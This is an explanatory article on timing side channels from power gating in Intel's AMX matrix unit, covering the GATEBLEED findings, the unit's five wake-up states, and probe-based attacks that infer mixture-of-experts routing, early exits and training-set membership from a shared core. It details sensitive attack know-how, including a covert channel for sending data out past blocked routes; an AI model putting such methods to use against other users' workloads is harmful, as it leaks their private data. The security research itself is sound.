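# Timing Side Channels from Power Gating in AI Hardware

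## What are power gating and timing side channels?

Power gating saves energy on a computer chip by cutting power to idle blocks of circuitry and restoring it when work arrives. Restoring power takes time, so the first instruction that needs the block finishes late. Anyone who can time that instruction can tell whether the block had been idle. This kind of leak is called a timing side channel, in which the time an operation takes unintentionally reveals secret information.

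Two programs may share a core, one of the many processors on a server chip, with the operating system running them in turn. One program runs an AI model for a customer, and the other belongs to a stranger. The core has a unit that multiplies matrices, and it cuts power to this unit after a period without use. The stranger's program waits for a while, then runs a single matrix instruction and times it. If the instruction finishes quickly, the unit already had power, so something on the core multiplied matrices recently, probably the customer's model. If the instruction is slow, the unit had lost power because nothing had used it recently. The stranger can therefore infer when the model is active without reading its memory or seeing its answers.

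Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues built this attack on Intel server processors in *GATEBLEED* (2025). Their experiments are the best available evidence on the subject.

### Leakage and the switch that stops it

A digital chip consumes power in two ways. Dynamic power goes into switching: whenever a circuit changes between 0 and 1, it charges or discharges a small capacitance. To a good approximation,

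$$P_{dynamic} = \alpha \, C \, V^2 f$$

where α is the share of the circuit that switches in each clock cycle, C is the capacitance, V the supply voltage and f the clock frequency. Static power is what the chip consumes even when nothing switches. A transistor that is off still lets a trickle of current through, and that leakage current multiplied by the voltage is power lost as heat.

On a chip with billions of transistors, this leakage adds up. In *ReGate*, Xue and Huang (2025) simulated AI accelerators modelled on Google's TPUs and estimated that static power accounted for 30% to 72% of the energy the chips consumed while busy.

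Engineers have several ways to reduce this waste. Clock gating stops the clock signal to an idle block. This stops switching in the block and cuts its dynamic power to almost nothing, but the block stays powered and continues to leak. It also keeps its data and can resume almost at once. Voltage and frequency scaling lowers V and f for a region of the chip, which keeps working but more slowly. Power gating disconnects the block from its power supply, which removes nearly all of the leakage as well as the dynamic power.

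A large "sleep transistor" disconnects the block. Designers put it either between the supply and the block (a header) or between the block and ground (a footer). Kim, Kosonocky and colleagues (2004), in *Experimental Measurement of a Novel Power Gating Structure*, built test chips with footers under a set of small adding circuits. They measured a drop in leakage by a factor of 43 at a supply of 0.9 volts, and by about 23 at 1.5 volts.

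All the current of the working block passes through the sleep transistor, so a small transistor slows the block down. In the same tests, a transistor equal to 2.6% of the block's total transistor size reduced the block's top speed by less than 2%, while one equal to 1.0% reduced it by up to 8.25%. A block also loses its data when its power is cut. Execution units, the parts of a processor that do arithmetic, are good candidates for power gating because they pass their results on and store little data.

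### Why waking takes time

When the sleep transistor turns back on, the supply line inside the block must recharge before the circuits on it can compute reliably. Letting all the current in at once could make this quick, but the surge would disturb the rest of the chip. The power wires have inductance, so a sudden change in current makes their voltage jump, and neighbouring circuits share those wires. Kim and colleagues woke eight of their blocks together at a supply of 1.5 volts and measured a disturbance of 133 millivolts on the ground line. When the blocks woke from an intermediate mode, in which they had kept a reduced voltage, the disturbance was 52 millivolts. Kim and colleagues therefore suggested going through the intermediate mode when switching a block from fully off to fully on.

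Another remedy is to turn the sleep transistor on gradually. *Power-gating noise minimization by three-step wake-up partitioning* describes the drawback, a minimum wake-up delay that the block incurs in full even after a very short sleep. The paper's scheme limits the current only while the signals inside the block are unsettled, then lets it rise quickly.

Physics sets only part of the wake-up delay. Designers set the rest by trading speed against electrical noise, so two blocks of similar size can have quite different delays. One block can also have several delays if it has several depths of sleep. Kim and colleagues' intermediate sleep mode preserved the block's data and caused less electrical noise on waking, but it cut leakage by a factor of only about 2.5. Intel's matrix unit seems to work similarly. Kalyanapu and colleagues measured five levels of readiness in it, with delays of up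 to about 20,000 cycles.

A cycle is one tick of the processor's clock. To turn cycles into time, divide by the clock frequency:

$$t = \frac{N}{f} = \frac{20{,}000}{2 \times 10^9 \text{ per second}} = 10 \text{ microseconds}$$

At 2 GHz a cycle lasts half a nanosecond, so 20,000 cycles take 10 microseconds. At 4 GHz they would take 5 microseconds. An attacker whose clock measures microseconds rather than cycles therefore needs the core's frequency to convert a cycle count into a duration.

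### When switching off pays

Turning a block off and on again costs energy. The control signal has to reach the sleep transistor, and the block's internal supply line has to recharge. Switching off saves energy only if the block stays idle long enough to earn that cost back:

$$(P_{on} - P_{off}) \times t_{idle} > E_{switch}$$

Here P_on is the power that the idle block leaks with its supply connected, P_off is the little that it still leaks when disconnected, and E_switch is the energy for one round of off and on. Solving for the idle time gives the break-even time:

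$$t_{break\text{-}even} = \frac{E_{switch}}{P_{on} - P_{off}}$$

For example, suppose a block leaks 0.5 watts when connected and 0.1 watts when disconnected, and that disconnecting and reconnecting it uses 2 microjoules. Gating saves 0.4 watts, so the break-even time is 2 / 0.4 = 5 microseconds, or 10,000 cycles at 2 GHz. Gating the block for an idle period of 20 microseconds saves 8 microjoules of leakage, a net gain of 6 after subtracting the switching energy. If the idle period lasts only 3 microseconds, gating saves 1.2 microjoules of leakage, which is a net loss of 0.8.

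The formula is slightly simplified, because savings do not build up at a steady rate after the switch opens. *Microarchitectural Techniques for Power Gating of Execution Units* (2004), by Hu and colleagues, gives fuller equations for processor units. In *Dynamic Power Gating with Quality Guarantees* (2010), Lungu, Bose and colleagues drew on that model for a break-even time of 9 to 24 cycles in the arithmetic units of their day. In their example, a unit with a break-even time of nine cycles is needed again in the third cycle after switching off, so the chip has used the switching energy and saved almost nothing. Larger blocks take longer to break even, and Xue and Huang arrived at 469 cycles for a whole matrix-multiplying array.

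The break-even time also depends on temperature. Usami, Hashida and colleagues found in *Adaptive Power Gating for Function Units in a Microprocessor* that it falls exponentially as the chip gets hotter. Hot transistors leak more, so disconnecting them takes less time to save the energy used in switching them off and on.

Power gating is hard to control well because the circuit must either cut the power or leave it on before the length of the idle spell is known. A common rule is to count idle cycles and cut the power once the count reaches a fixed threshold. Lungu and colleagues tested this rule on standard benchmark programs and found that it could save up to 99% of a unit's leakage energy in some stretches, but that in others the unit consumed 70% more than it would have without power gating.

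Switching a block off after a fixed number of idle cycles matters for security because whether the block has power then depends on when a program last used it. The power state is therefore a rough indication of recent activity, which a program can detect by measuring the wake-up delay. Intel has not documented the rule for its matrix unit, but the delays that Kalyanapu and colleagues measured grow with the time since the last use, as expected under a rule of this kind.

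### From a delay to a channel

Operating systems separate programs by separating their memory, which protects data but does little about the state in which one program leaves the hardware for the next. The best-known example is the cache, a small, fast memory next to the core. Data that some program fetched recently comes back sooner than data that has to travel from main memory, and attackers have used this timing difference for years to work out what other programs were reading. A power-gated unit offers the same opening, except that the shared state is only "used recently" or "not used recently", with perhaps a few grades between.

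Kalyanapu and colleagues break the attack into three steps.

1. **Reset.** The unit has to start in a powered-down state. Usually the attacker only has to wait.
2. **Trigger.** The victim's program uses the unit or leaves it alone, depending on something secret.
3. **Measure.** The attacker times an operation and infers which of the two happened.

The meaning of a slow result depends on whose operation the attacker times. In the example of the shared core, the stranger runs a probe, which is an instruction that an observer runs and times to learn the state of a shared unit. A slow probe means that the victim did *not* use the unit, since the probe had to wake it. An attacker elsewhere on the network has no program on the core and can only time the victim's reply. In that case, if the unit was asleep, a late reply suggests that the victim did use it and had to wait for it to wake.

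This mechanism limits an attacker in two ways. First, a probe wakes the unit and so destroys the state it measures. The attacker must let the unit power down again before the next reading, since probing too often gives a run of fast results that reflect only the attacker's own probes. Second, a fast probe shows that the unit was in use but not who used it. On a core with three or four busy programs, the attacker needs another way to connect the activity with the victim.

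A covert channel exploits the same physical effect, but the sender transmits deliberately. Suppose a program has access to confidential data and its operator has blocked every ordinary way of sending data out. The program and a partner on the same core can follow a prearranged timetable. The program multiplies matrices during an interval to send a 1 and stays idle to send a 0. The partner probes at the end of each interval and records whether the probe ran fast or slow. Researchers often build the covert channel first because a cooperating sender makes it easier to test whether the signal gets through. A working covert channel does not prove that a program that isn't trying to send data will leak anything of interest, which can happen only if the program's use of the unit depends on a secret.

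### Intel's matrix unit

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication. Large AI services normally do this on separate accelerator chips, but ordinary server processors also run a lot of AI. To make its Xeon server processors better at it, Intel added a matrix unit called Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX) to their cores.

According to Intel, AMX consists of eight "tile" registers of 1 kilobyte each, which hold pieces of the matrices, and a multiplier called TMUL. A program sets the shape of the tiles, loads them from memory, and then issues a multiply instruction. The most important instruction for the experiments is TDPBSSD, which multiplies tiles of signed 8-bit integers. TDPBF16PS does the same for bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI.

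A full-sized TDPBSSD instruction multiplies a 16 × 64 tile of numbers by a 64 × 16 tile, which takes 16 × 64 × 16 = 16,384 multiplications, each followed by an addition. Kalyanapu and colleagues give a peak rate of 1,024 of these multiply-and-add operations per cycle, so at that rate the instruction represents 16 cycles of work. A wake-up delay of thousands of cycles is far longer, so an observer may be able to see it in a single instruction.

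AMX first appeared in the 4th-generation Xeon processors (Sapphire Rapids). The 5th generation (Emerald Rapids) also has it, as do the Xeon 6 processors with "P-cores", Intel's term for its larger, faster cores (Granite Rapids). Not all newer Xeons have AMX, though. The Xeon 6+ chips of 2026 only support instructions up to AVX2, an older set for arithmetic on rows of numbers, an Intel spokesperson confirmed to Tom's Hardware. In *Diamond Rapids*, Intel's presentation of its next Xeon, Sistla still lists AMX, with support for more number formats. That chip is due in 2027, according to Roach (2026) in *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo*. AMD and Intel have also defined a shared set of matrix instructions related to AMX, the AI Compute Extensions.

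The matrix unit takes up 12% of total CPU area, according to xpu.pub's *Matrix Multiplication Comes to x86* (2026). A block of that size leaks a good deal of power when idle, and it is idle nearly all the time on a core that is serving web pages or searching a database, so the case for power gating it is strong.

The matrix unit is convenient because it sits in the core, close to the system's main memory, so a company can run a model on servers it already owns instead of buying accelerators. Intel names language processing, recommendation systems and image recognition as typical uses. Developers need little or no extra work to use the unit, since Intel has built oneDNN, its library of neural-network routines, into TensorFlow, PyTorch and other popular AI tools (Intel, 2022). A developer can therefore run AMX instructions without writing any, and may not know that the model's timing now depends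 on a power switch.

### Models whose work depends on the input

If a model performed exactly the same matrix multiplications for every input, another user on the same core could learn little more than when the model ran. In two designs, the multiplications vary with the input.

A mixture of experts is a model that sends each input through only some of its sub-networks, called experts. A small component called the router picks the experts for each input or, in a text, for each word or word fragment.

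Early exit lets a model stop computing once its confidence in an answer is high enough. The network has extra output points partway through, so an easy input can exit after a few layers while a hard one goes through all of them.

Early exit directly reduces the amount of matrix work, because the matrix unit doesn't compute the skipped layers. For a mixture of experts, the effect depends on the design. If all experts are the same size and every input uses the same number of them, the total work hardly changes between inputs, whichever experts the router picks. Kalyanapu and colleagues point to newer designs in which the experts differ in size or the number of active experts varies. In these designs, the router's choice changes how long the matrix unit works and how long it then sits idle, and the idle time determines whether the next instruction has to wait for the unit to power up.

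## How does a powered-down matrix unit show up in execution time?

Kalyanapu and colleagues ran one TDPBSSD multiplication on an Intel Xeon Gold 5420+, a 4th-generation Xeon, then ran another and timed it, with waits between the two ranging from about a hundred cycles to roughly a billion. The second multiplication took longer the longer the unit had been idle, and the time increased in steps, with flat stretches between them. If the unit never powered down, the second multiplication would take equally long after any wait.

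### The five states

The measurements fall into five levels, which Kalyanapu and colleagues named the warm state and cold states 1 to 4. The wake-up delay in this table is the time for one multiplication minus the 50 cycles it takes in the warm state.

| State | Time for one multiplication | Wake-up delay | Delay in microseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 50 cycles | none | 0 |
| Cold 1 | 600 cycles | 550 cycles | 0.3 |
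| Cold 2 | 6,000 cycles | 5,950 cycles | 3 |
| Cold 3 | 9,000 cycles | 8,950 cycles | 4.5 |
| Cold 4 | 20,000 cycles | 19,950 cycles | 10 |

The numbers are approximate. In their conference slides, Kalyanapu and colleagues put cold state 3 at 10,000 cycles. According to the slides, a "cycle" here is a tick of the time-stamp counter, a clock inside the processor that a program can read with one instruction. On this processor, the counter ticks every half nanosecond, however fast the core is running.

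Even the warm time of 50 cycles is longer than the 16 cycles of work in a full-sized multiplication. The unit is pipelined, so it can finish one multiplication every 16 cycles if they arrive back to back, but a single one takes longer to pass through.

For comparison, the slides give about 200 ticks for fetching data that isn't in any of the processor's caches. Cache attacks depend on timing differences of that size. Waking the matrix unit takes more than twice as long from cold state 1 and about a hundred times as long from cold state 4.

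The idle times that lead to each state are harder to determine than the delays, but two other figures give a rough range. In *Exploiting Intel AMX Power Gating*, Kalyanapu, Dizani and colleagues (2025) left the unit idle for about 20 milliseconds, or 40 million ticks, to make sure it reached cold state 4, so the last step down must come before then. They also found they could keep the unit in a moderately warm state by spending at least 6% of the time on multiplications. At 50 cycles each, this means one multiplication about every 830 cycles. The first step down therefore probably comes after hundreds or thousands of idle cycles, around a microsecond or less.

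The steps are also sharp. In a separate experiment, Kalyanapu and colleagues set the wait to end just before a step, and 200 extra cycles were enough to move the unit into a colder state.

The unit wakes much faster than it powers down. Kalyanapu and colleagues report that a single multiplication of any kind returns it to the warm state, even from cold state 4. The power-down sequence then restarts from the beginning. The delay therefore depends only on the time since the last multiplication, and is the same after an hour of heavy use as after one instruction.

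### Ruling out other causes

Several parts of a processor can make an instruction slow after a pause, because they save power when idle or keep recently used data close at hand. Kalyanapu and colleagues examined the likely causes, mostly by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the five levels remained.

The evidence counts against changes in core frequency as the cause of the delays. A core may slow down when it has little to do and speed up again when work arrives, and Intel's Turbo Boost can raise it above its normal speed when power and temperature allow. Turning Turbo Boost off did not affect the levels. Kalyanapu and colleagues then fixed the core at 13 speeds between 800 and 2,000 MHz and found all five levels at each one. The delays changed in size, but a gap of 9,000 cycles remained even at 800 MHz. The effect of frequency would also be too small. An instruction takes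 two and a half times as long at 800 MHz as at 2,000 MHz, which would turn 50 cycles into 125, far short of 20,000.

Fixing the core's speed, as this test does, may not fix the matrix unit's speed. In *THOR*, Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025), from the same laboratory, suspect that the unit has its own clock. They fixed the core at 2 GHz and ran many multiplications in a row. The first ones took as long as they would on a 1 GHz core, later ones matched 1.3 GHz, and then the unit reached full speed. A slow clock cannot explain the large delays, since halving the speed only doubles 50 cycles to 100. But starting a clock or changing its speed can also take time, which could account for some of the wake-up delay. The result also suggests that a unit in the warm state may still be speeding up.

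The five levels stayed in place whatever numbers the tiles held, so they don't come from the circuit finishing sooner on easy inputs, such as tiles with many zeros. Kalyanapu and colleagues did see the values have a slight effect on timing in the deepest states, which faded as the unit warmed up. Dizani and colleagues used that effect to build a separate attack on model weights.

A server processor slows down when its total power reaches a set limit, and some earlier attacks work only when that limit is low. Kalyanapu and colleagues varied the limit over its whole range, from 126 to 454 watts, and saw all five levels throughout.

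**Caches and prefetching.** Data that a program has not used recently may drop out of the cache, which would slow a later instruction for reasons unrelated to power. Prefetchers, circuits that fetch data before a program needs it, can also affect timing. TDPBSSD avoids both problems because it only uses tiles already in the core's registers and does not access memory. The attack also worked with all prefetchers switched off.

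Many Intel cores support multithreading, which lets them run two programs at once, and these programs compete for the core's units. Competition would slow an instruction while the other program is busy, whereas the matrix unit is slow after sitting idle. Kalyanapu and colleagues concluded that competition between threads plays no part in the delays, so switching multithreading off would not remove them.

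All five levels appeared under both Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.4 and Ubuntu 22.04, so they are not a quirk of one operating system. However, Kalyanapu and colleagues note on their project page that later versions of the Linux kernel show fewer levels. According to their slides, moving to Red Hat 9.5 removes the two deepest states, as does a firmware update from Lenovo. The operating system presumably has this effect through the power settings it controls. Anyone repeating the experiment on an updated server will therefore probably see fewer levels, with a largest delay closer to 6,000 cycles than 20,000.

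The levels also appear inside SGX enclaves, which are areas of memory that Intel processors shield even from the operating system. An enclave protects a program's data in memory, but the program shares the core's matrix unit with other programs and leaves it warm or cold for the next one.

### The core's own sleep states

The test of sleep states gave a less clear result. An idle core can enter one of several sleep states, which Intel calls C-states. C1 is a light sleep from which the core can resume quickly, and C1E, an "enhanced" version, also lowers the voltage. C6 shuts down much more of the core, which then takes longer to resume. If the matrix unit lost power only because the whole core was going to sleep, the delays would provide little information about matrix work in particular.

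Kalyanapu and colleagues found the same five levels whether C-states were enabled or disabled in the server's firmware. The core ran other instructions during the waits in that test, so it never slept. The matrix unit can therefore lose power while the rest of the core keeps working.

The result changed when the program slept during its waits, which lets the core enter C1 or C6. With C-states enabled and C1E disabled, the 20,000-cycle level remained. With both enabled, it disappeared, and levels of 3,000 and 9,000 cycles appeared. The conference paper describes these as new delays for cold states 2 and 4. On that reading, C1E roughly halves both delays, from 6,000 to 3,000 cycles and from 20,000 to 9,000.

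The matrix unit wakes faster when the core has been in a deeper idle state. Kalyanapu and colleagues take this to mean that C1E keeps the unit out of its deepest state. Whatever the reason, the core's power management and the matrix unit's are not fully independent, even if C-states don't cause the staircase.

The delay depends on how busy the core is. A core shared by several programs has little chance to sleep between them, so an observer should see all five levels. On a server with long quiet periods and C1E enabled, the largest delay would be about 9,000 cycles, which is less than half the largest delay on a busy core but still easy to measure on the same machine.

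### The power measurements

Ruling out other causes doesn't establish that power gating is responsible, since the list may be missing one. Kalyanapu and colleagues therefore also checked whether the processor uses less power as the unit moves into colder states, as it should if power gating is the cause.

They wrote two programs. One performed a single TDPBSSD multiplication, waited just long enough to bring the unit to a particular state, and repeated. The other was identical except that it left out the multiplication. They ran each program on every core and compared the average power of the whole processor package over 10 seconds. Both programs spend the same time waiting, so the difference in power comes from the matrix unit.

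Power fell from 142.08 watts in the warm state to 138.49 watts in cold state 4. That saves 3.59 watts (about 2.5%), or roughly 0.13 watts for each of the processor's 28 cores. Power fell in steps like those in the timings, and Kalyanapu and colleagues plot power and timing one above the other in a 2026 follow-up article.

An obvious objection is that the program with long waits performs fewer multiplications per second and would use less power even if the unit never switched off. If each multiplication takes energy E and the program runs one every T seconds, the multiplications add an average power of

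$$P = \frac{E}{T}$$

Doubling the wait halves this contribution, so it would fall in a smooth curve that flattens out early, without separate steps at much longer waits. The steps are therefore better evidence for power gating than the total drop of 3.59 watts, some of which may reflect the smaller number of multiplications.

The method could also underestimate the savings. If the program waited just long enough to reach a state, the unit spent most of that wait in warmer states, where it was still leaking current. A unit left idle for minutes might save more than the measured difference.

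### Hertzbleed and IdleLeak

Two earlier attacks also turn power management into a timing signal. As Kalyanapu and colleagues describe it, Hertzbleed uses frequency scaling. A processor needs more power for some data values than for others, and it lowers its frequency when power runs too high. The program then slows down by an amount that depends on the data, so its running time reveals information about those values. IdleLeak uses the C-states, exploiting the time a core needs to wake from sleep.

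Kalyanapu and colleagues compared all three attacks on the same server under different settings. Turning off Turbo Boost stopped only Hertzbleed, and disabling C-states stopped only IdleLeak. The matrix unit's wake-up delay remained after both changes, which is good evidence that it has a separate cause.

The matrix unit attack is closer to IdleLeak than to Hertzbleed. Hertzbleed's signal builds up over many instructions and depends on which numbers a program handles, while the matrix unit's delay falls on a single instruction and depends on whether and when a program used the unit. IdleLeak also times hardware as it wakes up, but it times a core, which sleeps only when it runs out of work. The matrix unit powers down even when its core is busy with something else, so the delay can show that a program has stopped multiplying matrices even if the program is still running.

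### How secure is the explanation?

Power gating is the only cause Kalyanapu and colleagues tested that fits all their measurements. In a news release from NC State (2025), the group's university, co-author Darsh Asher calls it "the root cause of this attack". The evidence is still indirect, because Intel has not documented how the unit manages its power. Lowering the unit's voltage in stages, without ever cutting it off, might produce similar steps in both time and power. Which mechanism is responsible matters to anyone designing a fix, but much less to an attacker, who only needs the delay to depend on recent use.

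Kalyanapu and colleagues say they reported the problem to Intel in stages between May 2023 and May 2024, and that Intel investigated and confirmed their findings. Rosario Cammarota, an Intel researcher, co-wrote the conference paper. Intel's involvement makes a basic mistake unlikely, though confirming the findings does not reveal how the circuit works.

The bigger limitation is that the measurements come from one research group and one processor model. However, Kalyanapu and colleagues published their code in September 2025, including a program that shows the levels and another that shows them inside an SGX enclave. They say that the full set of results takes about 40 minutes to reproduce and that the conference's reviewers verified them. This gives good reason to think the effect is real on the processor they used.

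The numbers may not carry over to other processors. On the project page, Kalyanapu and colleagues write that any processor with AMX "should work". This is plausible for the basic effect, since the reasons for switching off an idle matrix unit apply to every generation. But Intel can change the number of states, the delays and the idle times between generations without changing any AMX instructions. A software update alone removed two of the levels on the original server, so the table above is best treated as describing the Xeon Gold 5420+ with its 2024 software.

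### Two ways to read the delay

Suppose the matrix unit is in cold state 4 when a request reaches the victim's program, and a secret determines whether the program multiplies matrices. An attacker can time either the program's reply or a later probe. A slow reply means the program multiplied matrices and had to wait for the unit to power up, whereas a slow probe means the program didn't use the unit and left it cold.

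| What the victim does | Wake-up delay in the victim's reply | A probe soon afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies matrices | About 10 microseconds | Fast, about 50 cycles |
| Does not use the unit | None | Slow, about 20,000 cycles |

The two columns show opposite patterns because the unit only has to wake once. Waking it delays the victim's reply if the victim uses the unit, and delays the probe otherwise.

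Write w(τ) for the wake-up delay after the unit has been idle for a time τ. The time for the reply is then

$$T_{reply} = T_{other} + u \, \bigl( T_{matrix} + w(\tau_{before}) \bigr)$$

where u is 1 if the victim uses the unit and 0 if it doesn't, T_matrix is the time for the matrix work itself, T_other covers everything else, and τ_before is how long the unit had been idle when the victim started to use it. For simplicity, this assumes that the victim wakes the unit only once. The time for the probe is

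$$T_{probe} = 50 + w(\tau_{since})$$

in cycles, where τ_since is the time since anyone last used the unit. The victim's choice enters the first equation through u and the second through τ_since, which is short if the victim has just used the unit and long if it hasn't.

The equations also show why timing a probe gives a cleaner signal than timing a reply. A reply's time includes all of the victim's work, so the wake-up delay may be a tiny part of it. A single 10-microsecond delay adds only 0.2% to a 5-millisecond reply. A reply may also be slow because the model had more to compute. A probe always runs the same instruction with the same small amount of work, so its time varies only because of the unit's state or an interruption, such as the operating system pausing the attacker's program.

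Whether an attack uses a probe depends on which operation the attacker times, rather than on the attacker's location. A distant attacker can sometimes get the victim's server to run the probe. In one of the demonstrations on the project page, a server sends a 1 by running a matrix multiplication and a 0 by not running one. The client, which has no program on the server, then requests a page that always runs a multiplication and times the response. A fast response means that the server had used the unit shortly before, just as it would with a local probe.

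Each method works only if the unit is cold before the victim runs. If another program has just warmed it up, the victim's reply contains no wake-up delay and a probe soon afterwards is fast, whether or not the victim uses the unit. If the unit needs up to 20 milliseconds of rest to reach cold state 4, an attacker who wants the largest delay on every probe can take about 50 readings per second. Shorter rests allow more readings but make the difference between fast and slow ones smaller.

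A probe can also show roughly how long ago the last matrix multiplication ran, because each level corresponds to a range of idle times. If the probe takes 6,000 cycles, the unit has been idle for longer than if it takes 600. With five levels, one reading can carry at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. An attacker who needs only one bit can use any two levels as 0 and 1, which Kalyanapu and colleagues count as ten possible channels. The weakest, between the warm state and cold state 1, still has a difference of 550 cycles.

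## What do the delays reveal about a model's internal decisions and weights?

A single probe shows roughly how long ago a core multiplied matrices. To learn what a model decided, an observer needs readings timed to the model's work on a particular input. Kalyanapu and colleagues get these by having the observer send the input.

### Watching from the same core

The observer's program runs on the same core as the model and can send the model ordinary requests. After it submits an input, the operating system lets the two programs take turns on the core. On each of its turns until the model finishes, the observer's program times one matrix multiplication, which is fast if the model has just used the matrix unit. The observer then compares the number of fast and slow readings.

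Kalyanapu and colleagues illustrate the method with five probes. The table compares a model that runs all its layers with one that stops partway and fills the remaining time with instructions that keep the core busy without calculating anything.

| Probe | Model runs all its layers | Model stops early |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 cycles | 50 cycles |
| 2 | 50 cycles | 50 cycles |
| 3 | 50 cycles | 20,000 cycles |
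| 4 | 50 cycles | 20,000 cycles |
| 5 | 50 cycles | 20,000 cycles |

These numbers are illustrative. To get three readings of 20,000 cycles in a row, the observer would have to wait up to 20 milliseconds before each one. With shorter turns, the unit would be in a milder cold state and the slow probes would take perhaps 600 or 6,000 cycles, which is still easy to distinguish from 50. A small model may finish within a single turn, so the observer would get only one useful probe, right after the model stops.

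The observer needs a program on the core that runs the model, permission to query the model, and a clock that can time a matrix instruction. It doesn't need administrator rights, memory shared with the model, or access to the processor's power and performance counters. It also doesn't need the model's answer, confidence scores or response time. The attack works without multithreading because the observer's program and the model take turns on the core.

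The hardest part of the attack is probably getting a program to run on the right core. Kalyanapu and colleagues assume the observer can do this and don't measure how often a stranger on a cloud server would succeed. A provider could prevent this version of the attack by never letting two customers share a core.

The observer also chose the input, so the readings show how the model processes a text the observer already has. Watching another customer's query would be harder, because the observer would have to know when it started and separate it from other work on the core. The method is therefore mainly useful for membership inference, which relies on models processing records from their training data differently from new ones.

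### Detecting which expert ran

Kalyanapu and colleagues built a small mixture-of-experts model with two experts and a router that sent each input to one of them. They wanted to see whether probes could reveal the router's choice. Both experts were stacks of transformer layers, the standard building blocks of language models. Their hidden size was 256, meaning that each layer passed on 256 numbers for every word or word fragment (token). The larger expert had 24 layers, and the smaller one had between 10 and 22, depending on the test. The training set contained 784 English sentences and the test set contained 300.

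The larger expert keeps the matrix unit busy longer, so more probes are fast. The results depend heavily on the difference in depth. In this table, one of the two experts is the positive case for the true and false positive rates.

| Layers in the smaller expert | Gap | Accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 16 | 8 or more | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 17 | 7 | 98% | 98% | 2% |
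| 18 | 6 | 96% | 95% | 3% |
| 19 | 5 | 90% | 86% | 6% |
| 20 | 4 | 82% | 74% | 10% |
| 21 | 3 | 69% | 62% | 25% |
| 22 | 2 | 46% | 40% | 48% |

With a gap of two layers, the attack does no better than guessing. Its accuracy is 46%, and chance can easily explain the difference from the 50% expected from guessing. If each of the 300 test sentences counted once, the accuracy of pure guesses would have a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

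The pattern in the table suggests that the probes measure how much matrix work the model did, and that they identify the expert only because the two experts do different amounts of it.

The paper's abstract reports the 100% accuracy alongside a precision of 0.89. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, so a test with 100% accuracy must have a precision of 1. The results table gives 1 for routing at the larger gaps and lists 0.89 under membership inference. Kalyanapu and colleagues (2026) also call the 100% an upper bound for their routing function and level of noise.

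### Are unequal experts realistic?

The experiment only matters for real systems if their experts differ in size. The experts in Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral AI, are all the same size, although Kalyanapu and colleagues write that their design "mirrors Mixtral's expert asymmetry". *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes 32 layers, each with eight experts of identical dimensions and a router that picks two of them for every token. Each token therefore requires the same amount of matrix work, whichever experts the router picks.

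An expert in the experiment is a whole stack of layers, whereas a Mixtral expert is one block inside a layer, and Mixtral's router chooses again at every layer. Both models run only the experts the router picks.

In the 2026 article, Kalyanapu and colleagues justify the asymmetry differently. They call it "deliberate" and say that it reproduces a routing imbalance reported for production models. But a routing imbalance means that some experts receive more tokens than others, not that some experts are larger, and only a difference in size makes one token's path longer than another's.

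Experts of equal size are still the norm. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, describes the most common large design as one that sends each token to a fixed number of small experts, and treats unequal experts as a research frontier. *HMoE* (2024), for example, proposes experts with relative sizes from 9 to 23 and trains the model to send harder tokens to the larger ones.

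Some large models vary the work done per token, though by another method. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025) describes a model with 560 billion parameters that includes "zero-computation" experts, which return their input unchanged. A token uses between 18.6 and 31.3 billion parameters, averaging about 27 billion, depending on how many of these experts the router picks. Li lists a 2026 successor, LongCat-2.0, with a range of 33 to 56 billion.

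In LongCat-Flash, the heaviest tokens use about 1.7 times as many parameters as the lightest. That ratio is larger than the 1.5 between models with 24 and 16 layers, which the attack told apart perfectly. But LongCat-Flash routes each token separately at each layer, so the differences partly average out over a text. Every layer also does matrix work that no token skips. On a core with AMX, the unit would probably have many short idle periods instead of one long one, and short periods leave it in a warmer state. The LongCat team reports running the model on Nvidia's H800 chips, and nobody has tested whether wake-up delays would reveal its routing on a Xeon.

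Even where the attack works, it reveals much less than a full record of the router's choices would. One choice between two experts carries at most one bit per query. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, studied gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that picks four of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers. The number of possible choices per token sets a limit on the information:

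$$24 \times \log_2 \binom{32}{4} \approx 363 \text{ bits}$$

Some combinations are more common than others, so Nuriyev and Kulp used the frequencies they observed to lower this limit to 206 bits. They then trained a second model that reconstructed text from the choices alone and recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages. This explains why routing is sensitive, but their attack starts from a complete record of which experts ran. A probe of the matrix unit can't provide that record for a model with equal experts, because it shows only that something ran.

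Other side channels come closer. In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked DeepSeek-V2 Lite, which picks six of 64 experts for each token. When the model reads a prompt, it groups the tokens by expert and runs the experts one after another. An expert with more tokens takes longer, even if all the experts are the same size. On ordinary processors, the researchers detected these differences through the cache and memory pages, again with the observer on the model's core. On graphics chips, they used performance counters and the address-translation cache. They report a 99.8% success rate in inferring patients' private inputs from healthcare records and 92.8% in reconstructing responses. A company worried about leaks from a typical mixture of experts should probably look at these channels before power gating.

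### Detecting an early exit

Early exit suits this attack better than a typical mixture of experts, because it always cuts matrix work. Kalyanapu and colleagues tested the attack on a small six-layer image-recognition network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network can exit after its second layer if its confidence exceeds a threshold. They made both paths take essentially the same total time, so that timing the network's reply would not reveal which path it took.

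The observer timed one matrix multiplication after each run. Kalyanapu and colleagues set the threshold halfway between the average time after early exits and the average after full runs. Over 20,000 trials, this classified 99.72% of runs correctly. It caught 99.99% of the early exits and mistook 0.54% of the full runs for exits. The accuracy is the average of the two success rates, which suggests that the trials were split evenly. If so, the attack missed about one early exit and raised about 54 false alarms in total.

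They then moved the exit to see how many skipped layers the attack needs. They measured the result by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the test ranks a randomly chosen early exit above a randomly chosen full run. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 1.0 when the exit skipped four layers, above 0.997 for three and 0.85 for two. With one skipped layer, the signal was weaker but still measurable.

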